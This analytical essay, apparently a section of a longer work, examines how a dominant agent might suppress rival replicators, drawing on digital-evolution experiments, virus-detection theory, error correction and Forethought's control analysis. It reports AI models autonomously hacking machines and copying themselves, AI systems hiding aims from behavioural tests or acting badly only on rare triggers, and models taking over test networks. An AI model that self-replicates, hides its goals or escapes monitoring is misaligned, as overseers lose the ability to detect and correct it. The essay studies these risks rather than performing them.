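The 2024 study could recognise replicators only once they took over the soup. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a tool that detects replicators when they first appear, and their results weaken one of the earlier conclusions. Interaction between programs was no better at producing replicators than random search with a suitable mix of bytes. Running the soup produced a first replicator after about 5 million programs on average, while random sampling needed between 94,000 and 29 million, depending on the mix.

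| Where researchers searched | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Avida, 7 instructions | none in 8 billion |
| Avida, 8 instructions | 228 million |
| Avida, 15 instructions | 17 million |
| BFF, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| BFF, mix of bytes that favours copying | 94,000 |

An agent may be able to reduce how often new replicators arise by choosing what its computers run. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of the programming language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared in billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by chance.

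However, an environment that rarely produces replicators may still be easy to invade. When the researchers put a ready-made replicator into the SUBLEQ soup, it often took over quickly. A dominant agent that ran everything on a system like SUBLEQ would have fewer rivals arising within it, but no extra protection against one that came from elsewhere.

Restrictions on copying have a different effect. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled any interaction in which programs combined copied pieces beyond a set limit, replicators still appeared but could no longer take over. Even when the researchers banned copying altogether, so that programs could change only one byte at a time, 40 percent of very long runs produced a program that would have replicated if copying had been allowed. An agent that relies on such restrictions will accumulate potential rivals that begin to spread as soon as the restrictions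 fail.

### When something designs the variants

Ray doubted that programs written for real computers could evolve much, because almost any random change to their code breaks them. Hintze's self-copying genome had the same weakness. Ray still kept his creatures inside a simulated computer, because programs that evolved on real machines might keep changing and so be hard to eradicate.

Language models can get round this fragility because they can propose changes that have a reasonable chance of working. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested this with Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a memory and try to make each other crash. They had a language model write new warriors and rewrite existing ones, and kept the best fighters.

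Warriors that the model wrote in a single attempt beat an average of 1.7 percent of 294 human-written opponents. The researchers then ran 1,000 steps of rewriting and selection against each human warrior separately. Together, the resulting specialists could beat 89 percent of the human warriors. The model was poor at designing a winner outright, but the changes it suggested were good enough for selection to produce one in most cases. Kumar and colleagues note that this kind of guidance can speed up a search by orders of magnitude when most random changes produce programs that don't work.

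On average, each specialist beat or tied only 28 percent of the human-written warriors. In a second experiment, every new warrior had to fight all the previous champions. Over successive rounds, the warriors improved against human-written opponents they had never met, and one of them beat 80 percent. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained as varied as before.

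A long series of attacks by a dominant agent may therefore make the surviving rivals harder to destroy. A rival that has survived only one kind of attack may be helpless against another, but one that has survived many kinds may have a general defence that works even against weapons the agent hasn't used yet. This is another reason to use several weapons at once rather than one after another.

The convergence could help the agent, which can prepare for a common behaviour even if it can't predict the code. Kumar and colleagues could also estimate a warrior's strength without running it. A simple statistical model based only on the source code explained up to 46 percent of the variation in how many opponents a warrior could handle. An agent might use a better version to decide which new programs to examine first, though it would still misjudge many of them.

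The mutation-supply formula fails for designed variants, which may also inherit traits differently. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI systems could inherit traits that their predecessors acquired during use, which animals generally can't do. If unrelated systems also share improvements, a defence can remain in other systems after the lineage that discovered it is destroyed.

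### Evolution under a breeder

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competition already subjects AI systems to natural selection, because they meet Lewontin's three conditions for it. He expects selection to favour selfish traits, meaning those that increase AI systems' influence at people's expense. An AI can have such traits without a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he co-wrote, gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, so people lose some control.

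The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that meeting these conditions doesn't determine which traits will spread. Dogs meet all three, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich define domestication as control over reproduction, so they consider present AI systems domesticated. People decided how to build GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild. They could also make large changes deliberately, whereas natural selection usually works through small ones.

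They add that domesticated replicators can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Domestication also depends on how complete that control is. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often consider them only partly domesticated.

The reply supports the case for a dominant agent more than the case for today's AI companies. Competing companies may produce something that none of them wanted, because each fears falling behind. An agent without serious competitors does not face that pressure. If it also controls which replicators in its territory may reproduce, it can let them vary and select the ones that suit it. Evolution would continue under the agent's direction, and the agent would need early eradication only for replicators that escaped.

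This works only if the agent can tell what it is selecting. Müller and colleagues, replying to Boudry, argue that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A system that understands the tests could also hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already have selfish aims, so deception can't explain how selection produced them. That is a fair objection to a theory of where selfishness comes from, but hidden aims are a problem for a breeder wherever they came from.

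In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. A dominant agent would need such thresholds too, because its replicators could move gradually from a breeder scenario into an ecosystem one.

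Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems competing and reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger. But they doubt that blind selection would necessarily take over even then, since intelligent systems might plan their own evolution. Rivals that redesign themselves could threaten a dominant agent more than rivals that evolve blindly.

### AI systems that can copy themselves

Whether AI systems could escape a breeder's control depends partly on whether they can reproduce without help. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark with separate ratings for how well a model can make a working copy of itself and how well that copy can persist. Persistence matters because a copy can start a lineage only if it lasts long enough to reproduce.

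Success rates have since risen quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could install a working copy of an AI system on vulnerable machines without human help. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, two leading models of the previous generation, succeeded in 0 and 6 percent of attempts. Their successors, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 33 and 81 percent, although they were copying Qwen rather than themselves. A fairly small version of Qwen copied itself in 33 percent of attempts. Successful copies could go on to make further copies.

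At a success rate of 33 percent, four attempts per copy are enough for a lineage to grow. The rate would presumably be lower on machines with active defenders, and each copy also has to keep running long enough to make its attempts.

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Anthropic also said that small models might be only months away from copying themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes, according to KSL's story under the same headline. If so, a lineage would have far more places to start or hide.

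These results show that AI systems can multiply, but not yet that they can evolve. A system that can install a copy of itself might well be able to alter the copy too. Müller and colleagues regard self-copying as a step towards the ecosystem scenario, which Boudry thinks is further off.

### Competitive release

An agent that kills some replicators and misses others is selectively breeding them, even if it doesn't mean to. Boudry points out in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the replicators best at evading destruction are the ones that reproduce.

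Killing can also help the survivors directly. Members of a population usually compete for food, space or processor time, so an attack that removes only the susceptible members leaves more for the resistant ones. Ecologists call this competitive release. Wargo, Huijben and colleagues (2007) demonstrated it in *Competitive release and facilitation of drug-resistant parasites after therapeutic chemotherapy in a rodent malaria model* by infecting mice with a susceptible and a resistant strain of malaria. In untreated mice, the susceptible strain held the resistant one back. Drug treatment removed the susceptible strain, and the resistant one multiplied in its place.

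Doctors therefore face a choice. They can treat aggressively, killing susceptible cells as fast as possible, or they can aim for containment, using just enough of the drug to keep the total at a level the patient can tolerate. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent When Resistance to It Threatens the Patient*, worked out when each is better. Susceptible cells have two opposite effects on resistance: they crowd out resistant cells, and they occasionally mutate into new ones. A simplified version of the model is

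dR/dt = rR(1 − (R + S)/K) + urS

where R and S are the numbers of resistant and susceptible copies, r is their growth rate, K is the largest population the environment can support, and u is the chance that a copying produces a resistant mutant. Each susceptible copy slows the growth of the resistant population by rR/K and adds ur to it through mutation. Its overall effect is to hold resistance back only if

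R > uK

If there is room for a billion copies and the mutation rate is one in a hundred million, the threshold is ten resistant copies. Killing susceptible copies slows resistance when there are fewer than ten resistant copies, because the susceptible ones are then mainly a source of new mutants. Once there are more than ten, killing susceptible copies speeds resistance up, because it mainly removes competitors of the resistant copies.

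Hansen, Woods and Read found that containment can more than double the time before treatment fails, even if resistance carries no disadvantage. In other cases, containment makes the outcome worse.

Containment gains more time when the population is more crowded. Suppose there are 1,000 resistant copies and room for a billion copies. In the model above, holding the total at half the maximum nearly doubles the time until resistant copies reach that level, compared with killing all the susceptible ones at once. Holding it at a tenth adds about 10 percent, and holding it at a hundredth adds only about 1 percent, because copies barely compete when they have plenty of room.

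In *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria by maintaining sufficiently large sensitive populations*, Hansen, Karslake and colleagues (2020) tested whether susceptible *E. coli* could help contain resistant *E. coli*. A computer adjusted the antibiotic dose to keep each population below a fixed density limit. Mixed populations stayed under the limit longer than populations that began with the same number of resistant bacteria and no susceptible ones. The difference appeared only when the limit was high enough for the bacteria to compete strongly.

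The oncologist Robert Gatenby has developed a form of containment for cancer called adaptive therapy. In a small trial for advanced prostate cancer, he and his colleagues gave the drug abiraterone until a blood marker of the tumour fell to half its starting level. They then stopped the drug until the marker returned to its starting level, and began again. *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone in metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Gatenby and colleagues, 2022) reports that the median time before the disease progressed was 33.5 months in 17 patients treated this way, compared with 14.3 months in 16 patients who took the drug continuously. The researchers did not assign patients to the two groups at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

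The best strategy depends mainly on whether resistant variants exist before the first strike. If there are none, quickly killing every susceptible copy ends the lineage. Any resistant variants will survive that attack, and in a crowded population they can then spread more easily because their susceptible competitors are gone.

Competitive release is therefore a weak objection to early eradication. A new lineage of a thousand randomly mutating copies almost certainly includes no resistant copy, and it is too small for competition within it to matter. The objection is much stronger when an agent keeps using the same weapon against a large rival population that it failed to destroy early.

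Containment is an awkward strategy for an agent that wants to remain dominant, because it works best when the rival population is large and only delays the moment when resistant copies reach the limit. The agent could use the delay to develop a second weapon.

The agent could also compete with new rivals by occupying the resources that dead ones leave behind. Harmless gut bacteria suppress dangerous ones such as *Clostridioides difficile* in a similar way, which is why antibiotics that kill the harmless bacteria can bring on that infection. But if the agent uses copies of itself or replicators it has bred to occupy those resources, it must make sure that these do not become rivals.

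### Weeds that look like rice

A rival can also survive by escaping notice. For centuries, farmers in Asia have weeded barnyard grass from rice fields by hand, pulling out the plants they recognised and leaving many that looked like rice. Some populations now closely resemble rice seedlings, with upright stems and green bases, while their relatives spread outwards and are often reddish at the base. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov.

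For *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry* (2019), Chu-Yu Ye and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 328 barnyard grass plants from the Yangtze basin. They estimate that the rice-like form split from the ordinary form about 1,000 years ago, and found signs of selection in genes that affect the plant's shape, including one that controls stem angle. The farmers did not set out to breed a weed that looked like rice. As Darwin wrote of human breeders, in a passage Boudry and Friederich quote, "Man can act only on external and visible characters."

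A weeding campaign can appear to succeed while this happens. Suppose weeders remove 90 percent of ordinary plants and 80 percent of mimics in each generation, and every plant they miss leaves eight descendants. The number of ordinary plants then falls by 20 percent each generation, while the number of mimics grows by 60 percent. If one plant in a million is a mimic at the start, the whole population shrinks for 19 generations, to about 2 percent of its original size, and then begins to grow. By then, more than a third of the plants are mimics.

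Killing more aggressively works poorly against a mimic. Farmers who pulled up everything that might be barnyard grass would have pulled up rice as well. An agent has the same problem with any rival that resembles its own copies or something else it wants to keep.

Mimicry evolved because every weeding left some plants to reproduce. Complete eradication leaves no survivors to pass anything on. Smallpox, the only human disease ever eradicated, has not come back in a better-adapted form. Similarly, a replicator that arises from random code inherits nothing from the ones an agent destroyed earlier, so the agent can keep using the same weapon against each new arrival.

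The agent loses this advantage if someone is designing the rivals. A designer who learns which rivals the agent has found can make the next one harder to recognise, even if the agent has destroyed every earlier one.

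## Whether every rival can be found

To destroy a rival early, the agent has to observe the place where the rival is growing, recognise it as a rival, and act before it escapes. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, about three rivals in every thousand escape, which is about three a year if 1,000 new rivals appear annually. A single look is therefore not enough, and the agent must either look many times or find a rule that does not require it to recognise rivals.

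### What there is to observe

Freitas's nanomachines would be detectable by their heat. A rival program would not, but it has to use processor time, change files or send messages, and the agent can notice this activity only if something records it. The computer scientist Fred Cohen examined several computer systems for *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and was surprised to find that none tracked who owned a program that another user was running. He suggested keeping a list, for each file, of every user who had affected it. A user who appeared in unusually many lists would be suspicious.

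A loyal AI could probably monitor a person well enough, but Forethought warns that one monitoring a much more capable AI might have a complete record of what that system did without understanding the purpose of its actions. The agent might therefore have to keep its own AI as capable as any other, possibly by prohibiting anything better.

### Repeated inspection

Repeated inspections can be very reliable together even if each one often misses. Suppose the agent inspects a growing lineage once per doubling and has a 50 percent chance of discovering it each time. If the inspections are independent, the lineage goes undetected through 20 of them with probability (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

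A rival's growth can also help the agent find it, because a larger lineage has more copies to notice. If the agent has only a 1 percent chance of noticing each copy at each doubling, a lineage that grows from one copy to 512 has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of staying hidden.

Both calculations fail if the inspections share a weakness. Let b be the fraction of rival designs that the detector cannot pick up at all, p the chance of discovering any other design at one inspection, and n the number of inspections. The chance that a rival gets through is

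M = b + (1 − b)(1 − p)^n

More inspections shrink the second term towards zero but don't change b. If one design in 10,000 is invisible, M never falls below one in 10,000. With p at 50 percent, most of the rivals still at large after 14 inspections are invisible, so further inspections achieve very little. An agent that faces 1,000 new rivals a year would expect an escape about every ten years, compared with every thousand years in the calculation without blind spots. A rival's growth doesn't make it easier to find if all its copies have the same invisible design, unless their combined use of energy or materials eventually reveals them.

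Some rivals can survive repeated inspections even if no design is completely invisible. Suppose the chance of discovery per inspection varies among designs, with every value from 0 to 100 percent equally common. The average chance is 50 percent, yet one rival in 21 survives 20 inspections, because the survivors are mostly those that were hard to discover from the start. A detector's average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform over a long series of inspections.

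A second detector helps to the extent that it has different blind spots. Two detectors that each miss one design in 10,000 will together miss one in 100 million if their blind spots are unrelated. If the second also misses a tenth of the designs that the first misses, together they miss one in 100,000. Two copies of the same detector are no better than one. Forethought suggests having several very similar AI systems do the same task, but to protect against random failures in one of them rather than shared blind spots.

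The agent could look for blind spots by building harmless test rivals and trying to find them. If it finds all of 30,000 test rivals chosen at random, it can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in 10,000 of designs like those. However, real rivals may use designs that nobody thought to test. Forethought describes a related difficulty in testing AI systems for loyalty. Some inputs are easy to recognise but practically impossible for a tester to produce, such as the factors of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A disloyal system could behave well until it saw such an input, and every tester would miss the problem for the same reason. Forethought suggests supervising a system closely whenever it meets a recognisably new kind of input, and examining its internal computations as well as its behaviour.

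The figure of one in 10,000 also holds only if rivals aren't adapted to evade the detector. Selection gradually raises the share of hidden designs among survivors, and an intelligent designer can raise it much faster. If a designer finds the detector's one blind spot and shares it, the detector could miss nearly every later rival.

### What follows an alarm

Almost everything the agent inspects will be harmless, so even an excellent test will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a billion new programs appear each year, 1,000 of them are rivals, and a test flags 99.9 percent of the rivals and 0.1 percent of the harmless programs. The test will produce 999 correct alarms and about a million false ones, so about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. If the agent repeats the test 20 times on every program, and the mistakes are independent, it will flag about 20 million harmless programs at least once.

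The agent could run a different, equally accurate test on the programs flagged by a single round of the first. If the two tests err independently, this leaves 998 rivals and about 1,000 harmless programs, so about half the programs still flagged are rivals. But the agent now misses two rivals a year instead of one, because a rival escapes detection if either test clears it. An agent that can't tolerate the extra miss has to investigate the million programs flagged by the first test some other way.

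The harm from a false alarm depends on how the agent responds. If it destroyed every program it flagged, it would wipe out a million harmless ones a year and give their owners a reason to hide future programs. If it only paused each flagged program for closer study, most false alarms would cause only a delay. Cohen was willing to flag many programs that are not viruses, and even to miss some viruses, to catch a large number of them.

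He proposed watching for events that are rare in normal use and raising an alarm when they pass a threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, though the defender can keep changing it. Staying below the threshold may also slow the virus down, which can help the defender. A program limited to one doubling a week needs 20 weeks for 20 doublings, and the agent can spend that time looking for it in other ways.

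After a correct alarm, the agent still has to remove every copy. Cohen notes that if a computer system keeps running during the cleaning, infected programs can reinfect cleaned ones, possibly indefinitely. The defender has to clean faster than the virus spreads, or isolate part of the system, clean it, and move on to the next. Imprecise removal sometimes works too. Deleting every file written after a certain date removes any virus that started after that date, along with much legitimate work. An agent with good backups could use this method more often than most computer users can.

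### Cohen's proof

Cohen also proved that no program can identify all computer viruses without error. He defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a possibly changed copy of itself.

1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, it correctly answers whether that program is a virus.
2. Write a new program, C, that contains D and begins by running D on C itself.
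3. If D answers "virus", C does nothing further. It infects no other program, so D was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", C infects other programs. D was wrong again.

A perfect detector would therefore misjudge C, which is a contradiction, so no perfect detector exists. Keeping D secret doesn't avoid the problem, because C is a possible program even if nobody knows enough to write it. Secrecy does make the agent less likely to meet C.

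According to Cohen, the proof still applies when a detector watches what programs do, because the same action can be legitimate in one program and harmful in another. A compiler, which translates programs into a form that computers can run, counts as a virus by his definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Cohen also showed that no program can always tell whether two altered versions of a virus are equivalent, so an agent that has caught one member of a lineage has no perfect method for recognising the rest. A review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists other problems in malware analysis that no program can solve in every case, including detecting harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

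These results limit the agent less than they may seem to. Cohen notes that some detection scheme exists for any particular virus. If a virus marks infected files with 1234567 on the first line, a defender can refuse to run files that begin that way, though this stops working if an attacker changes the mark to 123456. The proof rules out a detector that never misses a virus and never flags a harmless program. It does not show that hard cases are common, or that a detector must miss many real viruses. A detector that flags every program never misses a virus, although it is useless for any other purpose.

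The proof also applies to computers with unlimited memory. On a real computer, a detector could in principle follow a program until the machine stopped or returned to an earlier state. But even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10^301 possible states, so this is impossible in practice for all but very small programs.

### Allowing only what the agent has verified

If an agent can tolerate rejecting some harmless programs, it can forbid every program except those it has verified as safe. It then never has to recognise a rival. Security engineers call the list of permitted programs an allowlist. In a stricter version, each program comes with a mathematical proof that it will never do certain things, such as write to another program. A small checker confirms the proof before the program may run, which is usually much easier than finding the proof.

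Cohen's contradiction is not a problem here. If a checker approved C, C would infect other programs, so a reliable checker must refuse it. C does nothing once refused, so the only loss is one harmless program. The theorem then guarantees that the agent will refuse some harmless programs, but not that some rivals will get through.

If a billion harmless programs are submitted each year and the checker can verify 99 percent of them, it will still refuse about ten million. These will probably include many of the most novel and complicated programs, since those are the hardest to prove anything about. A mind that learns keeps changing, so the agent would have to verify it repeatedly, limit what it learns, or keep resetting it to a tested state. A very cautious institution could even halt technological progress to avoid unfamiliar situations, as Forethought observes, though that might leave it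 unprepared for some later danger.

In the abstract of his original study of computer viruses, Cohen (1984) concluded that only three kinds of system could be protected from them: systems in which users share nothing, systems that cannot run general-purpose programs, and systems that limit both sharing and how far information can travel from one user to the next. He thought only the last kind was of practical interest. A limit that stops a virus from passing through a chain of users also stops a useful program from spreading the same way.

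The rule is weakest in the physical world. An operating system can refuse to run a program, but nothing comparable can stop a self-copying machine from using sand or sunlight. There the agent must search for unapproved activity, and it again needs detectors with few shared blind spots. The search is a little easier than before, because the agent only has to tell approved things from unapproved ones, not judge how dangerous each is. It could put a hard-to-forge mark on everything it makes. But any planet with life on it is already full of unapproved replicators, such as bacteria. Unless the agent is willing to sterilise the planet, it must exempt them, and a rival that resembles a bacterium may be exempted too.

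Secretly built computers create the same difficulty, because software on the agent's own machines can't enforce a rule on a machine the agent doesn't know about.

Rivals can also arise inside systems that the agent has approved. Cohen discusses a compiler designed by Ken Thompson that recognises the program that lets users log in and adds a secret way in for its author. It also adds the same sabotage to new versions of the compiler. An inspector could read all the source code of the new compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong, because the corrupted compiler adds the sabotage only when it translates them. Cohen's countermeasure uses the difficulty of recognising equivalent programs to the defender's advantage. The defender writes a new login program and compiler so different from the originals that the corrupted compiler cannot recognise them in the time it has.

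Verification covers only the properties that someone thought to specify. For example, two programs might each obey a rule against copying themselves and still copy each other. An approved system might also change after approval, so the agent would have to police its own parts. Permitting only verified programs is a strong defence on computers that the agent fully controls, but it shifts much of the risk to flaws in the checker, the hardware and the wording of the rule.

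### Ashby's law

A more general objection is that rivals can take far more forms than the agent has responses. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made this idea precise in his law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different possibilities. Suppose a controller has ten possible responses to 1,000 possible disturbances, and using the same response against two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. At least one response must serve for 100 or more disturbances, so there must be at least 100 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the controller will often fail.

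Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of outcomes, disturbances and responses, and K is the variety that passive protection absorbs without any response. In the example, using logarithms to base ten and no passive protection, V(D) is 3 and V(R) is 1, so V(E) is at least 2, which corresponds to 100 outcomes.

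People often quote the law as saying that a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever it controls. Principia Cybernetica Web says this is untrue in general because it leaves out K. Its example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet usually finds food and avoids poisons of many kinds.

The agent can also avoid the law's demanding conclusion when one response has the same effect on many disturbances. A refrigerator slows the growth of thousands of species of bacteria without identifying any of them. Cutting the power to a building stops every program that depends on that power, including programs nobody has examined. The agent therefore needs enough responses to cover the different ways rivals can do harm, rather than a separate response for every rival.

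This is a real reduction, but nobody can be sure that a list of those ways is complete. New technology can add to it, and an intelligent rival will look for a kind of harm the agent can't counter. Broad responses also affect harmless things. If the agent cuts the power to a building on every false alarm, it will soon leave few buildings usable.

### How much an agent has to control

In Forethought's study, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman try to work out how short the list could be. They think a rival could threaten the dominant institution mainly by acquiring enough military power or by escaping into space and building up its strength there.

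A rival that wanted to hold territory against the institution would need military forces so large that they would probably be easy to detect. One that wanted to destroy the institution would need to cause destruction worldwide, because the institution could keep copies of everything important in many places. On this view, the institution might only have to prevent extreme destructive power and unauthorised space travel. It might also need to suppress certain ideas or technologies if these could corrupt or outclass its AI systems, but Forethought thinks this fairly unlikely. Forethought calls its estimate of the minimum control needed more speculative than its argument that sufficient control is possible.

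Such an institution would be trying to stay in power, which is easier than preventing evolution altogether. Replicators could multiply and change for a long time without approaching either forbidden capability, and the institution could ignore them. It would have fewer things to look for and fewer false alarms. By the time it intervened, though, a rival might have millions of copies and some resistance to the institution's weapons. An agent that wants to strike early also has to watch for the steps that lead towards a dangerous capability.

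In their account of military threats, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most uncertain about cybersecurity. They suggest that hacking might cause worldwide problems in a highly centralised world even if it would not in a decentralised one. Keeping spare copies in many places protects the institution against a bomb, but if all the copies run the same software, one flaw could disable them all at once.

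AI systems have become much better at finding such flaws. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that an Anthropic model had become the first to take over AISI's small, weakly defended test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in spring 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every run they completed. That network had no deliberately planted way in, but nobody was actively defending it, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.

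Defenders can use the same abilities. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, planned to tell an audience in November that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. A dominant agent with the best AI and the most computing power could search its own systems for flaws before any rival did. Those advantages may well be enough against a rival with a few stolen computers. They are less reassuring if the flaw is in the monitoring system itself, because a rival that can alter the agent's records can hide designs the detectors would otherwise catch.

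## Keeping the agent's goals unchanged

Goal drift, an unintended change in what the agent or its copies pursue, could end the suppression of rivals even if no rival ever defeated the agent. If the agent destroyed every rival for ten thousand years and then stopped, it would only have delayed their evolution.

The record of human institutions gives reason to doubt that an agent could keep its goals unchanged. According to Forethought, people's goals change when they are hungry, as they age, under social pressure, and when they meet new facts or arguments. Governments also have to replace their leaders, and the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. A digital agent would still meet new facts and arguments. It need not age or die, but that may help less than expected, since an analysis by Anders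 Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

The agent has to protect the record of its goals, the computations that use the record, the copies it makes of itself, and the way those copies behave as they learn. Engineers understand well how to protect all of these except the last.

### Storing the goal

The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit and go by the majority. Suppose each copy has a chance p of one in 1,000 of flipping before the next check. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two have flipped, which has probability

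3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶

With nine copies, at least five must flip. There are 126 ways to choose five copies out of nine, so the probability is about 126p⁵, or roughly 10⁻¹³. Adding more copies quickly makes errors negligible, even over very long periods. If a goal takes up 10¹⁵ bits and the agent checks 21 copies of it once a year, the chance that any bit is wrong after a billion years is about 0.035 percent.

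The agent has to repair the bad copies after every vote. Information stored during a computation decays and needs active maintenance, as Gács (1986) points out. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, calculated how fast an uncorrected memory loses its contents. After s periods, the chance that a bit is still right is

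½ + ½(1 − 2p)^s

If a stored bit has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping in each period, the chance that it is correct after 1,000 periods is 57 percent, little better than chance. Keeping nine copies without repairing them helps only slightly, because the majority is right 66 percent of the time. If the agent instead compared the copies in every period and reset each one to the majority value, the chance of a wrong bit after 1,000 periods would be about one in eight billion.

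Keeping nine full copies also wastes space. Engineers use codes that spread each piece of information over many bits, and a theorem about noisy channels gives the minimum extra space such codes need for long messages. At an error rate of one in 1,000, that minimum is about 1.2 percent.

These figures hold only if errors are independent. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a single event corrupts most copies of a bit, 21 copies are hardly safer than nine. Forethought's example is a meteor that hits a computer and destroys all its data, however well encoded. The remedy is to keep copies far apart and replace any that are destroyed. Accidents that damage many bits together are usually easy to notice, but sabotage may not be, since an intruder can make the same subtle change to every copy.

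### Computing with faulty parts

A well-preserved goal is of no use to an agent that miscalculates what the goal requires. Von Neumann's lectures asked how to build a reliable machine out of parts that sometimes fail. His first answer was to run three identical machines on the same input and let a voting device pick the majority output. If each machine is wrong with probability η and the voting device fails with probability ε, the combined output is wrong with probability

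η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Suppose the machines are wrong 10 percent of the time and the voting device fails 0.5 percent of the time. One vote reduces the error to 3.3 percent. Tripling the whole arrangement and voting again reduces it to 0.8 percent, and a third round reduces it to just over 0.5 percent. More rounds can't bring the error below 0.5 percent, because the last voting device fails that often. If voting devices fail a sixth of the time or more, repeated voting makes the output steadily less reliable until it is no better than chance.

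Tripling also takes too many parts to be practical for long calculations. Each further step triples the number of parts, so a calculation of 160 steps would need more parts than there are electrons in the universe, by von Neumann's estimate.

His better design carries each signal on a bundle of wires. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93 percent of the wires are active and "no" if at most 7 percent are. After each step, extra components push the share of active wires back towards 0 or 100 percent, before errors build up. With parts that fail 0.5 percent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires goes wrong about 3 percent of the time. A bundle of 10,000 goes wrong less than once in a billion operations, and one of 20,000 less than once in 10¹⁸. But if the parts fail more than about 1.07 percent of the time, the design is unreliable however large the bundle.

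The cost of reliability grows very slowly with the length of the computation. According to Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, the number of parts has to increase by a factor proportional to

log(N/δ)

where N is the size of the error-free circuit and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong result. Von Neumann argued for this and later mathematicians proved it. Suppose the agent accepts a one-in-a-million chance of error. Going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion then raises the overhead per operation by only two thirds. Correction may even save resources overall, as *Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design* (2023) argues, since it lets a designer use less reliable parts. Ordinary computers are already so reliable that few of them need any of this.

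Von Neumann called his own assumption of constant, independent failures unrealistic. He also noticed that a circuit feeding its output back into itself can make one mistake and then repeat it indefinitely. His remedy was to shuffle the wires between passes. A learning agent faces the same problem on a larger scale, because once it has stored a wrong conclusion, its error correction will preserve that conclusion as reliably as everything else.

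### Copying the agent

The agent also needs its copies to have the same goals. Bostrom suggests encrypting a replicator's instructions so that almost any random change is fatal. In Hintze's experiment, a mutation survived because it fell in a comment, where it did no harm. Encryption removes such harmless places because, with a suitable cipher, one flipped bit scrambles a whole block of the decrypted program, and the program then almost certainly fails to run.

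A fingerprint, a short number computed from the entire program, gives similar protection. If a machine starts a copy only when the copy's 256-bit fingerprint is correct, about one in 10⁷⁷ randomly damaged copies will pass. Majority voting repairs errors, and encryption and fingerprints stop copies with unrepaired errors from reproducing, so natural selection has no copying errors to act on.

The check must run outside the new copy, since the damage might have disabled the copy's own checking routine. Neither method stops deliberate changes, because anyone with the right keys can encrypt and approve an altered program. Even perfect copies stop being identical as soon as they have different experiences.

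### Resets, supervision and tests

Forethought's main remedy for drift through experience is to reset each copy often to a state that the institution has tested thoroughly. Suppose a copy has a one-in-a-million chance of drifting each day. If it runs for 1,000 years without a reset, it has a 31 percent chance of drifting at some point. With daily resets, at most about one copy in a million has drifted at any moment. An agent with a billion copies would still have up to 1,000 drifted ones at the end of each day, but none would have had more than a day to act on its new goals.

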